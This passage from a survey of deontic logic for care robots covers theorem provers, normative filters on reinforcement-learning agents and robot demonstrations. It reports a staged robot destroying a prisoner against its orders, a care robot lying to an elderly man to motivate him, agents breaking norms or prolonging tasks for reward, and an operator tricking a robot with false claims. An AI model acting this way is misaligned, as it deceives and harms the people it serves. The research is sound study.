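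The published sketch has a gap, however, when a quantifier outside an operator applies to something inside it. For example, "there is a resident x whom the robot believes to be asleep" and "there is a resident x whom the robot does not believe to be asleep" are both true on most evenings. Both contain the formula B(robot, asleep(x)), and RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* page describes replacing each such formula with a single propositional letter. The two sentences then become s and ¬s, a contradiction from which a robot could prove that it may do anything. Giving the letter a place for x would avoid this, but the prover could then exchange names in that place, which shadowing is meant to prevent. The code may handle such formulas in some other way. They are hard to avoid, since the manager's instruction to help anyone the robot believes to be injured has this form.

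No one seems to have published a proof that the program is sound (proves only what the rules allow) or complete (proves everything they allow). Govindarajulu and colleagues left both proofs for future work in 2019. *Argument-based inductive logics* treats soundness and completeness as beyond its scope and refers readers back to the 2019 paper.

Oswald, Rozek and Ferguson (2024), in *Modeling C0 Family Logics for Artificial Intelligence*, gave models to a family of small fragments of DCEC that cover belief, obligation and goals. They proved that the rules are complete for all of these fragments but sound only for those without time, and a robot that must deliver at eight needs to reason about time. Work on the software has gone toward uncertain beliefs. Giancola (2023), in *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents*, presented a reasoner called ShadowAdjudicator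 for beliefs such as "the other driver will very likely run the red light".

ShadowProver could become faster by calling a different first-order prover, without any change to its own method. It calls SNARK, which dates from the 1990s, and its developers planned to connect it to others. According to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026), Vampire, another prover, won every division of the field's main competition in July 2026, for the second year running. The competition ranks provers partly by how many problems they solve within a time limit, which is close to what a robot needs.

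### LogiKEy

Another approach is to translate the operators away. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* presents LogiKEy, a framework that runs deontic logics on provers for higher-order logic, or HOL. HOL has quantifiers over properties and functions as well as things, so it can describe possible worlds directly:

- The sentence d becomes a property of worlds, "the robot delivers in w".
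- O d becomes "for every world v that is ideal relative to w, the robot delivers in v".
- Axiom D becomes "every world has at least one world that is ideal relative to it".

An ordinary prover can work with the translated formulas. In Ross's paradox, for example, the step from O l to O(l ∨ b) becomes the step from "in every ideal world, the letter arrives" to "in every ideal world, the letter arrives or burns".

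Logicians call this a shallow embedding. A deep embedding instead defines the formulas of the deontic logic as a data type inside HOL. Proofs about these formulas usually need induction, which is hard to automate.

LogiKEy uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which can pass a problem to many outside provers at once. *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) describes embeddings of standard deontic logic and of a conditional logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, designed for contrary-to-duty obligations. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) proves that the second embedding is faithful, meaning that a translated formula is provable in HOL exactly when the original is valid. The embedding also gave Carmo and Jones's logic its first theorem prover. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex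 Ethical Theories* (2019) extends the embedding with quantifiers and with contexts of use, which determine whom a word like "I" refers to. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) shows for propositional modal logic that provers can find the proof of faithfulness automatically.

LogiKEy thus has the kind of guarantee that ShadowProver lacks. But a shallow embedding translates a logic's semantics, and DCEC has no semantics for its modal operators. The models of Oswald and colleagues might make such an embedding possible for the fragments they cover.

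Translation also seems to work well in practice. Steen, Sutcliffe and Benzmüller (2022), in *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics*, tested it on a standard library of first-order modal problems and found it reliable and successful when paired with state-of-the-art provers. *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (2018) instead uses MleanCoP, a prover built for modal logic, for a variant of standard deontic logic, partly because its proofs stay in the modal language and don't need translating back. This matters if overseers are going to read the proofs.

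Higher-order logic (HOL) is undecidable, which is a drawback for robots. Propositional standard deontic logic is decidable, but once it is embedded in HOL, a general HOL prover is not guaranteed to return an answer. LogiKEy therefore seems better suited to designing and testing a norm base than to checking a robot's next action.

### SLEEC rules in Datalog

Languages at the other extreme can express very little. The rule about opening the curtains for an undressed user comes from a method for collecting social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules from professionals such as lawyers and ethicists. Each rule is a default followed by a chain of exceptions, in the form "if A, do B, unless C, in which case do D, unless...". Troquard and colleagues translate such rules into propositional logic and prove that deciding whether an obligation follows is co-NP-complete, even if every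 condition and obligation is a single propositional variable or its negation.

In *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots' Decision Making Using Datalog*, Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard simplify the task with two restrictions. They keep sensed facts separate from obligations, so rules only derive what the robot ought to do from what it senses. They also require obligations to take effect immediately, without time limits. Their program uses the Datalog engine Soufflé to derive every current obligation from a list of facts.

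An extended version of the curtain rule covers a care home with many users, many rooms and one robot. A laptop with 16 GB of memory handled a million users and ten million rooms in about 12 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of rooms. The double-effect checks took seconds with fewer than 40 formulas, but they involved much harder questions.

Adding rules slowed the program far more than adding facts did. In a second experiment, a software agent chose which charity should receive a donation, and each additional charity added an exception. Increasing the number of past donors from 100 to a million barely changed the running time, but for rules the researchers report only that the engine can handle up to 1,000 in under 15 minutes, without optimisation. This would be much too slow for a robot at a bedroom door. A care home's rules would probably run faster, though, because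 all 1,000 rules in the experiment come from one chain of exceptions. The translation of each exception has to rule out every later one, which makes about half a million conditions in total. A thousand separate norms with two or three exceptions each would produce a much smaller program.

A prover can answer quickly and still be wrong, depending on how the rule was translated. The extended curtain rule adds a final exception that the robot must not open the curtains if the user is in a different room from the window. Suppose a dressed, calm resident asks the robot to open the curtains in someone else's room. Mirani and colleagues give the last exception priority, so the robot leaves them closed. In the earlier translation by Troquard and colleagues, an exception counts only if all the exceptions before it apply. The resident is dressed, so the first exception fails and the robot ought to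 open the curtains. The care home surely wants the first result, but both translations start from the same kind of English sentence.

The Datalog program can also produce conflicting duties. If two residents share a room, both ask, and only one is dressed, the program derives a duty to open the curtains and a duty not to open them. Soufflé does not flag this, because "open" and "not open" are two different relations. Mirani and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the rules for consistency.

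### Machine-written proofs

This advance checking should soon take much less work, because language models now find formal proofs at scale, as Ciliberto and colleagues report. Engineers could use such models to look for the missing soundness proof for ShadowProver, or to find out how its algorithm has to change. They could also do some of the robot's reasoning offline. A propositional norm base with 20 sensed facts has only about a million possible inputs, so they could store a proved verdict for each and have the robot look it up. At run time, an AI prover may find many proofs sooner than older methods do, but Church and Turing's undecidability results apply to every program, including AI. A robot that must act by eight o'clock still needs either a restricted language or a rule for what to do when it has found no proof in time.

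## Deontic constraints on learned behaviour and learned planners

A theorem prover can check a robot's plan only if the plan is written as formulas, and many robots have no such plan. Some act on a policy from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Others plan with a world model, a learned program that predicts the result of each action. In both cases training produces numbers, none of which an engineer could read as a formula such as O d. Engineers therefore have to use a deontic logic to filter the robot's choices from outside or to shape them during training.

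### Filtering the actions of a trained agent

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) added a logic-based filter to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man. In the game, Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets worth 10 points each, while two ghosts wander about. Winning earns 500 points and colliding with a ghost loses 500. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each, but the researchers forbade the agent from eating them.

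The agent can only move in one of four directions or stop, so the norm base needs extra rules that connect these moves to eating. For example, moving north counts as eating a scared ghost if the ghost is within one cell of the cell to the north. At each step, the prover SPINdle derives which moves are forbidden, the supervisor removes them from the list, and the policy chooses among the rest. If no move remains, the supervisor picks the "lesser evil", which is the move with the highest number of rules satisfied minus rules broken. Every rule has the same weight, so in a care home this method would treat waking a resident as being as bad as giving her the wrong medicine.

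The researchers ran 100 games for each set-up. The agent in the table had learned to hunt ghosts.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Eat no ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts and avoid four risky places | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

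The filter clearly worked, although the absence of violations in 100 games is still compatible with a violation in up to about 3% of games. Its main weakness is that it checks only the next move. Pac-Man can walk into a corner where every move breaks the norm, or eat a power pellet and a ghost in the same step, before the ghost counts as scared under the rules. The researchers found such places by reading the supervisor's violation reports and added a norm against entering them, which did not require retraining the agent. Checking only the next move would be a bigger problem for a duty with a deadline. A care-home robot that drives away from the medicine cupboard at half past seven breaks no norm, but by the time a filter could intervene, the robot might be unable to deliver the eight o'clock dose on time.

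Later papers modified this design. Hatschka and colleagues replaced the prover with answer set programming and evaluated their version over 1,000 games. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* moved the supervisor into training, where it penalises violations, and derived the ban on eating ghosts from a more abstract duty to be benevolent. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, added a technique for counting violations to widen the range of norms the supervisor can handle.

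### Changing a policy until it meets an obligation

An engineer can also build the obligation into the policy, which allows for duties that take many steps to fulfil. Makarova and Abbas, who keep a robot's mission separate from its duties, do this for duties of the form "reach the goal with at least a given probability, without passing through a hazard first". Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that makes the required outcome as probable as possible.
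2. At one state, list the actions that keep the probability of the outcome, measured from that state, at or above the required level.
3. Switch to the listed action with the highest expected reward, if that is an improvement.
4. Repeat for the other states until nothing changes.

In one test, a robot on a six-state map had to reach a target with probability at least 0.3. The algorithm raised the policy's value from 14.64 to 26.03 and then stopped, because no single change could improve it further. The best policy that met the duty had a value of 78.71. Random exploration can help the algorithm get past such points, but not reliably. On the same map with a hazard to avoid, the most successful setting found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. Each computation took a fraction of a second, but the maps were far smaller than a care home.

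The second step also has a gap as printed. Suppose the care-home robot must deliver medicine with probability at least 0.8. The lift works 90% of the time, and once upstairs the robot takes a route that always succeeds, so the overall probability is 0.9. Another upstairs route earns more reward and succeeds 85% of the time. The algorithm switches to it because the probability of success from upstairs, 0.85, is still above 0.8. But the probability from the start is now 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the robot no longer meets its duty. Makarova and Abbas's proof that every intermediate policy meets the constraint does not cover this case. An engineer could close the gap by recomputing the probability from the start before accepting each change.

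The method developed from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), in which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation. They gave a simulated drone a duty to visit a checkpoint by placing a high reward there, forced it to fly elsewhere, and verified that the secondary duty held from where the drone ended up.

### Obligations learned from demonstrations

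Both methods need someone to write the norms. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) have the agent infer the norms by watching others who behave properly. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a state, the agent treats that action as obligatory there. If demonstrators differ, it treats each of their actions as permitted. It treats any action that no demonstrator takes in that state as forbidden. The agent then uses reinforcement learning only in states where more than one action is permitted.

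The researchers tried this in a simulated supermarket, whose norms include not stealing, not colliding with other shoppers and not blocking the exit. The first task was to fetch a shopping basket. From 1,000 demonstrations, the agent learned a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 locations in which it had to act. It then completed the task almost every time from the start of training. An ordinary learner, which lost 50 points for each violation, needed about 1,500 practice rounds to do as well. On a full shopping trip, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations in a single early round.

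The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the demonstrators were ordinary learners rather than people, and they had already committed violations during 2,500 rounds of training. The saving is real only if good demonstrations are available without that training, as they might be from a care home's staff.

A more basic difficulty is that the agent cannot tell a duty from a habit. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one. If every nurse turns left out of the lift because it is quicker, the agent learns a duty to turn left. A second algorithm looks for more general duties by comparing what changed between the places two shoppers both visited. From two trips it correctly derived that a shopper ought to get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. If both shoppers had bought milk, it could also have derived a duty to buy milk.

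The claim that the agent never violates a norm holds only if the demonstrators make no mistakes and every action succeeds. If a real robot skids into a place no demonstrator visited, it has no permitted action, because the default is prohibition and there is no fallback. The paper suggests that the general duties could guide the robot back.

### Legal rules over a world model

Waldner and colleagues use a simulated arm that pushes a cube, planning with a world model under rules written in defeasible deontic logic. Even the strictest planner let the cube enter the forbidden centre cell in about a third of runs. When the researchers gave the same planner and rules the cube's true position instead of predictions from camera images, compliance rose to 93%, so most of the failures came from perception and prediction. The average error was 3.1 cm, in cells 13.3 cm wide, but for one push in a hundred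 it was 19 cm or more.

The rule was also ambiguous. "Keep the cube out of the centre" might apply to the cube's midpoint or to every part of it, and to its whole path or only to where it comes to rest. When the researchers rescored the same 400 runs under each reading, the share that obeyed the rule ranged from 65.5% under the strictest to 97.8% under the most lenient. Someone drafting the rule in words would probably not notice the ambiguity.

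The rules were easy to change because they were kept outside the learned parts. When a coloured sign forbade the centre, the arm pushed the cube in on 7.4% of the occasions when it could have, compared with 53.5% when the sign permitted it. The researchers also inserted a new rule in the middle of runs. In 152 of 400 runs, the cube was then in the centre illegally, usually because it had entered under a permission that had just lapsed. In 114 of those runs, the duty to leave an illegal cell led the arm to move the cube out by the next step. Each legal verdict took 16.6 milliseconds, and the planner took 12.5 seconds per action.

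### Why a penalty is not an obligation

The simpler method of subtracting points for each violation and letting the agent learn the rest produces an agent that will break a norm whenever doing so gains more points than the penalty removes. The software agent that planned earthquake relief behaves the same way.

Under the Pac-Man scores above, a win adds 500 points, a loss subtracts 500, and eating a scared ghost adds 200. In a hypothetical game, a scared ghost stands between Pac-Man and the last pellets. Pac-Man wins 90% of the time after eating the ghost and 70% of the time after going round it, so the expected score from winning or losing is 400 points in the first case and 200 in the second.

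| | Eat the ghost | Go round |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 600 | 200 |
| Penalty of 250 | 350 | 200 |
| Penalty of 450 | 150 | 200 |

A penalty of 250 exceeds the 200 points for eating the ghost but still doesn't deter the agent, because eating the ghost also removes an obstacle. A penalty of 450 works until somebody doubles the points for winning and losing, after which eating the ghost is worth 550 and going round it 400. Under the prohibition F(eat), eating the ghost is a violation whatever the scores are, though the agent may still do it if nothing enforces the norm. By contrast, an agent that eats the ghost and takes a penalty of 250 has made no mistake if its only standard is the score.

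One reply is to make the penalty for violations very large, which can work well. This builds on the restraining bolt, a technique from De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues' *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) that is named after a science-fiction device. An authority writes temporal formulas about an agent's behaviour and attaches rewards to them. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) switched to penalising violations, because an agent rewarded for compliance can prolong its task to collect more rewards.

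*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) applied these penalties to agents based on neural networks. On a smaller Pac-Man maze, agents without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With a penalty of 1,637 points, about eight times the value of a ghost, agents ate one ghost every 110 to 210 games, depending on the learning method. Penalties could also enforce a contrary-to-duty norm that required agents to give up a turn after eating a ghost. With one of the methods, agents never violated this norm.

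To find the right penalty size, however, the researchers had to try 100 settings for each set of norms and train five policies for each setting. If the rewards or the norms change, someone may have to repeat the search. A large penalty for violating one norm can also lead to more violations of another. When one norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost early in the game and another forbade eating ghosts, too high a penalty for violating the second led to more violations of the first.

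A better reply is to give the norms strict priority over reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a version in which the agent learns two estimates for each action, its expected reward and its expected number of violations. The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and chooses the most rewarding of those, so no amount of reward can outweigh an extra expected violation. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) extends the idea to several norms in order of priority, with an algorithm that calculates the penalties needed. The algorithm is practical only for small problems. For two norms in a modest environment, it needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

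Strict priority can also keep an agent from acting at all. In an example from Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions first should never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk. Ignoring risks below a threshold would let the car drive, but it would again choose by reward whenever the risk was below that threshold. Strict priority also lets an agent trade one violation for another. An agent that minimises the expected number of violations will commit one for certain to avoid a 60% chance of two, although a person with a duty not to push others aside is not permitted to push one resident to reduce the risk of bumping into two.

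The 2026 paper therefore gives up strict priority and lets a large gain for a less important norm outweigh a small loss for a more important one. In its tests, moving back towards strict priority improved compliance with the more important norm only slightly and made compliance with the less important one much worse.

Some exchange rate of this kind seems unavoidable when actions have uncertain results, and the logic-based methods also have one. The Pac-Man supervisor treats a ghost one cell away as eaten, Makarova and Abbas set a required probability, and Waldner and colleagues add a safety margin in centimetres. Stating the duty separately lets a care home's manager decide how much risk of an unannounced entry to accept without also deciding how many minutes of saved time it is worth.

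### How language models judge obligations

An engineer might hope to avoid writing formulas or penalties by asking a large language model what the robot ought to do. These models can process ordinary English, so nobody would have to translate the care home's rules.

Language models' judgements about obligation can depend heavily on wording. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) took everyday statements that describe no duty and added words such as "must" or "ought to". OpenAI's GPT-4o classed 2% of the original statements as deontic and 98% of the altered ones. The added words influenced people much less. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people's average rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

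Part of this effect comes from the question, because a sentence with "must" is grammatically deontic whether or not the duty is genuine. When the question was instead whether the sentence demanded compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday statements, with or without the added words, though the words still misled some other models. Providing both examples and an instruction to reason cut the average share of false positives across six models from 88% to 28%. In 110 scenarios where someone could not fulfil a duty, the modal words had no consistent effect on whether models judged that the duty still applied.

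The opposite error, missing a duty, may matter more for a robot. GPT-4o recognised only 6% of the sentences that described a duty without using a modal word. For example, a resident's daughter who says "Dad always gets his tablets with food" may be stating a requirement.

Newer models do well on short, explicit rules. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a classic puzzle in which the solver chooses which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. For "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", the right cards are "blood" and "no gloves". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved all 80 puzzles about duties and 70% of those about arbitrary patterns of letters and numbers. People also find the puzzles about duties easier. Weaker models did much worse, often because they overlooked the word "not", which is a serious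 fault when the rule is a prohibition.

Long rulebooks were harder for models. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested them on US tax law, housing law, immigration appeals and airline baggage rules. A model could answer directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, for a solver to run. On 35 difficult tax cases, OpenAI's o3 had the best result, 44.4%, when it wrote Prolog. On 80 difficult baggage cases, o3 scored 37.8% when it answered directly, 18.5% when it wrote Prolog without examples and 90.8% when it had examples to follow. Many of the Prolog programs ran without errors but gave the wrong answer, so a solver does not protect against rules that the model has mistranslated. The models tested go up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

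Language models also use words such as "must" and "should" less often than people do. According to *The Deontic Gap* (2026), human advice-givers used them about 48 to 51 times per 10,000 words in two settings, while eleven language models ranged from 13 to 33.5. This finding concerns style, not judgement, but style could lead to errors of judgement. If one model summarised the manager's instructions for a robot and left out the "must", a second model that relied on such words might miss the duty.

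These results favour using a language model to draft the norm base and a logic to apply it. Once the manager has approved F(enter without knocking), the verdict no longer depends on how a visitor phrases a request. The model's wording bias can still affect the draft, but people can inspect the draft and test it on cases whose answers they know before the robot acts on it. When the norm base does not cover a situation, the robot could ask a model the same question in several wordings, with and without "must", and call a nurse if the answers differ.

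## Published demonstrations on robots

Researchers have mostly tested deontic logics on formulas, software agents and simulated machines, but a few groups have built them into physical robots. Judging these demonstrations requires knowing whether the robot was physical, which operators the proof used, who supplied the facts, and whether the researchers repeated the trial or compared it with another.

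### A robot that takes revenge

Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, argue that a badly engineered robot could show a purely "intellectual" form of akrasia, or weakness of will, and they staged an example with a pair of physical robots. Their definition, which Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce in their slides, concerns a forbidden action and an obligatory one. Doing the forbidden action is akratic if:

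1. The agent believes that it ought to do the obligatory action.
2. It desires to do the forbidden action.
3. Doing the forbidden action rules out doing the obligatory one.
4. The agent knows this.
5. When it acts, its desire overrides its belief about what it ought to do.
6. It does the forbidden action.
7. It does so because of its desire.
8. Later, it believes that it ought to have done the obligatory action instead.

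The formal version uses DCEC's operators for belief, obligation, desire, knowledge and intention. It expresses "overrides" in the fifth condition as two statements, that the agent intends the forbidden action and that it does not intend the obligatory one. For the seventh condition, a prover must be able to derive the forbidden action from premises that include the desire, but not from the same premises without it.

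The akratic robot is Robert, a small Nao humanoid. In the story, enemy robots called sparkbots have knocked Robert over and damaged it, leaving it with a lasting desire to destroy them. Robert has orders to detain any sparkbot it meets. In the first sequence, Robert catches one, proves that it ought not to destroy its prisoner, and destroys it anyway. In the second, a control framework connected to Robert's operating system is active, and Robert resists the desire.

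The researchers attribute the revenge to an engineering mistake. Robert began as a rescue robot with a self-defence module, and its handlers later added a module for managing prisoners. Each module had seemed safe when checked alone, as had the add-on in the story about the hospital robot that decides to sell drugs.

Obligation matters in this demonstration because a robot can be akratic only if it acts against a duty it believes it has. But the researchers supplied the injury, the desire and the order, and one staged sequence with the framework and one without it cannot show how reliably the framework works.

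The fifth condition also conflicts with DCEC's own rule R14. Under R14, if a robot recognises that a real duty applies, it intends to fulfil that duty, but under the fifth condition the robot has no such intention.

Bringsjord and Giancola give another example with an obligation operator, in which a Nao robot dives to save a character called Bert. The premises state that the robot knows that the payoff of not diving is below a threshold, that the payoff of diving is above it, and that it has no obligation to dive. From these, the lab's provers derive that the dive is supererogatory (good, but beyond what duty requires), that the robot intends it, and that it happens. The premises do not require the dive to be permitted. In DCEC, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so the robot would still dive if an engineer added a norm forbidding it.

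### Three robots and five pills

In 2015, the same laboratory gave three Nao robots a test of self-consciousness proposed by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In Floridi's puzzle, each of three robots receives one of five pills. Three of the pills are harmless, while the other two are "dumbing" pills, which leave a robot unable to speak. A human asks the robots which pill they received, and an answer counts only if it comes with a proof. Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, staged the test as follows:

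1. They gave the robots access to a DCEC prover and the rules of the test.
2. Instead of handing out pills, a tester tapped sensors on the robots' heads. The researchers had muted two of the robots, but the robots had no information about which.
3. The tester asked, "Which pill did you receive?" Each robot tried to prove that it knew it had not taken a dumbing pill.
4. All three proofs failed, so each robot tried to say "I don't know". Only the robot that could still speak made a sound.
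5. That robot heard itself, added this fact to its premises and tried the proof again. It succeeded, and the robot announced, "Sorry, I know now!"

The proof is that the robot could not have spoken if it had taken a dumbing pill. It did speak, so it had not taken one.

The printed premises concern only knowledge, speech and time. It is common knowledge that a robot cannot speak after taking a dumbing pill. The third robot knows that it took either a dumbing pill or a placebo, and it knows the order of events. Two more premises let it draw conclusions from what it knows, and the last is that it knows it has just said "I don't know". Neither the premises nor the conclusion contains an obligation, so the test demonstrates DCEC on robots but not deontic reasoning. Bringsjord and colleagues justify the test as a step towards moral competence, since a morally competent agent knows what it itself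 ought to do, but they leave the role of self-knowledge in moral decisions to later work. Bringsjord does not believe that the robots are conscious, and claims only that they can pass the test.

People supplied every fact except the last, which the robot gets by recognising its own voice. The researchers did not model how it does this, and they note that what a robot hears might come from another agent that sounds just like it. Robots of the same model may well share a voice, so a muted robot could hear its neighbour say "I don't know", mistake the voice for its own and prove that it had taken a placebo. In the researchers' simulated version of the test, the program gives the robot the fact that it has spoken. The paper describes one demonstration on physical robots and reports no success rate.

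### Simulated robots with a duty to help

In *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, Bello, Licato and Bringsjord give a simulated robot a duty to help injured comrades. The robot can either give an injured comrade a medical kit or push him over a ledge into lava. Once it has found an injured comrade and formed the intention to help, a virus takes control of its movements and makes it attack.

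The researchers compared three cases. In the first, the robot has no way to tell its own actions from the virus's, and it attacks. One premise in this case is that anyone who acts knowing the effects intended the action, so a prover can derive that the robot intended both to help and to harm, which the researchers treat as absurd. In the second case, the robot also has a rule that counts a result as self-caused if the robot formed an intention to act, perceives itself acting that way, and knows of no other event that would have had the same result. The attack fails this check, so the robot shuts itself down. In the third case, there is no virus, and the robot helps.

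The comparison is clear because the first two cases differ only in self-monitoring. But the researchers assume that every agent perceives everything that happens, and they had not yet checked their proofs by computer when they wrote the paper. Shutting down also leaves the comrade injured and the duty to help unfulfilled, and the robot has no contrary-to-duty obligation, such as calling for someone else to help. The method works only if a virus that controls the robot's movements cannot control its power switch.

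RAIR Lab also simulated its case of two injured soldiers and one health pack, with the obligations encoded in DCEC. The robot recognises the dilemma and first looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose. This forced choice presumably comes from outside DCEC's printed rules. The lab was responding to a demonstration by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, in which a robot with very simple ethics hesitated between two humans in danger and saved neither.

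### HERA and the robot IMMANUEL

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents a software library that runs on a physical robot called IMMANUEL, which can explain its ethical decisions to people. HERA contains several ethical principles written as formulas, but no norm base, and checks which of the available actions satisfy each principle. Someone must first describe the situation in a causal model, which lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, what the agent intends, and how good or bad each action and consequence is.

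In one example, a care robot wants an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise. It tells him that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is a lie, but it works. The false belief has a value of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. The researchers compared the verdicts of three principles on this case and two others:

| Principle | Divert a trolley from five people to one | Throw a man off a sinking boat to save three others | Lie to Mr Smith |
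|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The utilitarian principle permits only the action with the highest total value, so it forbids doing nothing in all three cases. The Pareto principle forbids an action only if an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. It therefore permits doing nothing in the trolley and lying cases, but not on the boat, where the man would drown anyway. Double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is a means to Mr Smith's good health.

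This comparison is more systematic than those in the other demonstrations, although it compares principles on written cases and not a robot's behaviour. The verdicts also depend on how the modeller describes the causes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program forbids pushing a man in front of a trolley to stop it. In HERA, a modeller could write that pushing kills one person and that not pushing kills the others. These equations have the same form as those for diverting the trolley, so the double-effect principle would permit the push. The principle would forbid it only if the modeller wrote that the man's death saves the others.

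HERA's formulas have an operator for intention but none for obligation, so an engineer cannot enter "the robot ought not to lie" as a premise. The nearest equivalent is to give lying itself a negative value, so that lying violates the double-effect principle. HERA does have the advantage of using several principles, since a conflict between them can prompt the robot to stop and ask a person, as Lindner and colleagues intend.

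### Robots that supply some of their own facts

People supplied almost all the facts in these demonstrations, but PERI.2, a robot built at Rensselaer, gets many of its facts from cameras. RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Robotics* describes it as an industrial arm with a three-fingered hand, touch sensors and three cameras with image recognition. Software turns what the robot perceives into predicates, and a planner called Spectra reasons with them to produce a plan of ready-made movements. AGI Society's *Accepted Papers* (2022) lists an early paper on the robot.

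The lab set PERI.2 three main goals: solving a coloured-block puzzle whose rules appear as pictures, bending a splint around an artificial arm, and working in artificial fog. Slowik (2025) reports in *Hybrid cognitive robotics+ & explorations therein with the robot peri.2* that the robot solved physical logic puzzles and a social deduction challenge. It did not succeed at fitting splints, sculpting from literary prompts or working with an obstructed view.

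PERI.2 is good evidence that a prover can work with facts from cameras, at least when those facts concern small blocks in a laboratory. It is not evidence about obligations, because the rules of a puzzle are hard constraints that define which arrangements count as solutions. A robot that puts a block in the wrong place has not solved the puzzle, but it has no resulting duty to apologize or report the mistake.

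*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a more recent demonstration that does involve obligations. Its system, SLEEC@run.time, applies SLEEC rules, like the one about opening the curtains, while a robot is operating. The researchers tried it on ARI, a humanoid from PAL Robotics, in an assistive-care scenario. They packaged some of ARI's abilities into modules, each representing an obligation, such as greeting the user or displaying an exercise. The enforcement software triggers the module for whichever obligation applies. In a test with one representative rule, ARI carried out the correct obligation for the conditions.

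ARI comes closest to the care-home robot because it is a physical machine that acts because a norm requires it to. But the test used only one rule, and the researchers present it as a proof of concept. It shows that the software can connect a verdict to a robot's behaviour, but it doesn't cover conflicts between obligations or cases where the robot fails to carry one out.

### Words that sensors do not deliver

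Norms use terms such as "injured", "undressed" and "authorised", which no sensor measures directly. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (Briggs, 2012) objected that proposals for ethical robots, including the 2006 method of Bringsjord and colleagues, assumed that the robot already had the morally relevant facts. Even a perfect ethical reasoner would give wrong answers if another part of the robot gave it false information.

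Briggs illustrates this with a thought experiment about a robot in a room full of soda-can towers. Its only norm is that it must not knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else, and a malicious operator wants it knocked down. Because the norm is so simple, any mistake the robot makes must come from the facts and not from its ethical reasoning.

The first robot, M1, refuses the order "knock down the red tower". The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and M1 knocks the tower down. A programmer could add a rule that driving into a tower destroys it, but the red tower might also be hidden behind another, or another might fall on it. The number of cases grows quickly if the robot can also throw or repaint things, and a robot that considered them all might never act.

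The next robot can predict this result, but it believes whatever the operator says. The operator tells it that its sensor is broken and that the red tower is green, and it drives ahead. The robot after that trusts its own sensors over the operator's word, so the operator says instead that the owner has given him the tower, and the robot knocks it down. The last robot stops believing an operator who has given it an unethical order. This defeats the malicious operator, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest one who has forgotten which tower is which.

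These failures need different remedies. M1 perceives the tower correctly but checks the wording of the order instead of the effects of its movements. A robot could check those effects with a world model, though the model's predictions are sometimes wrong. For the claim about ownership, the robot needs a rule about who has the power to change the relevant fact, because even a better camera could not show who owns a tower. If only the owner can give the tower away, the operator's claim is not enough, and the robot should ask the owner. The same rule would stop a visitor from cancelling a resident's medicine by saying that the doctor had agreed.

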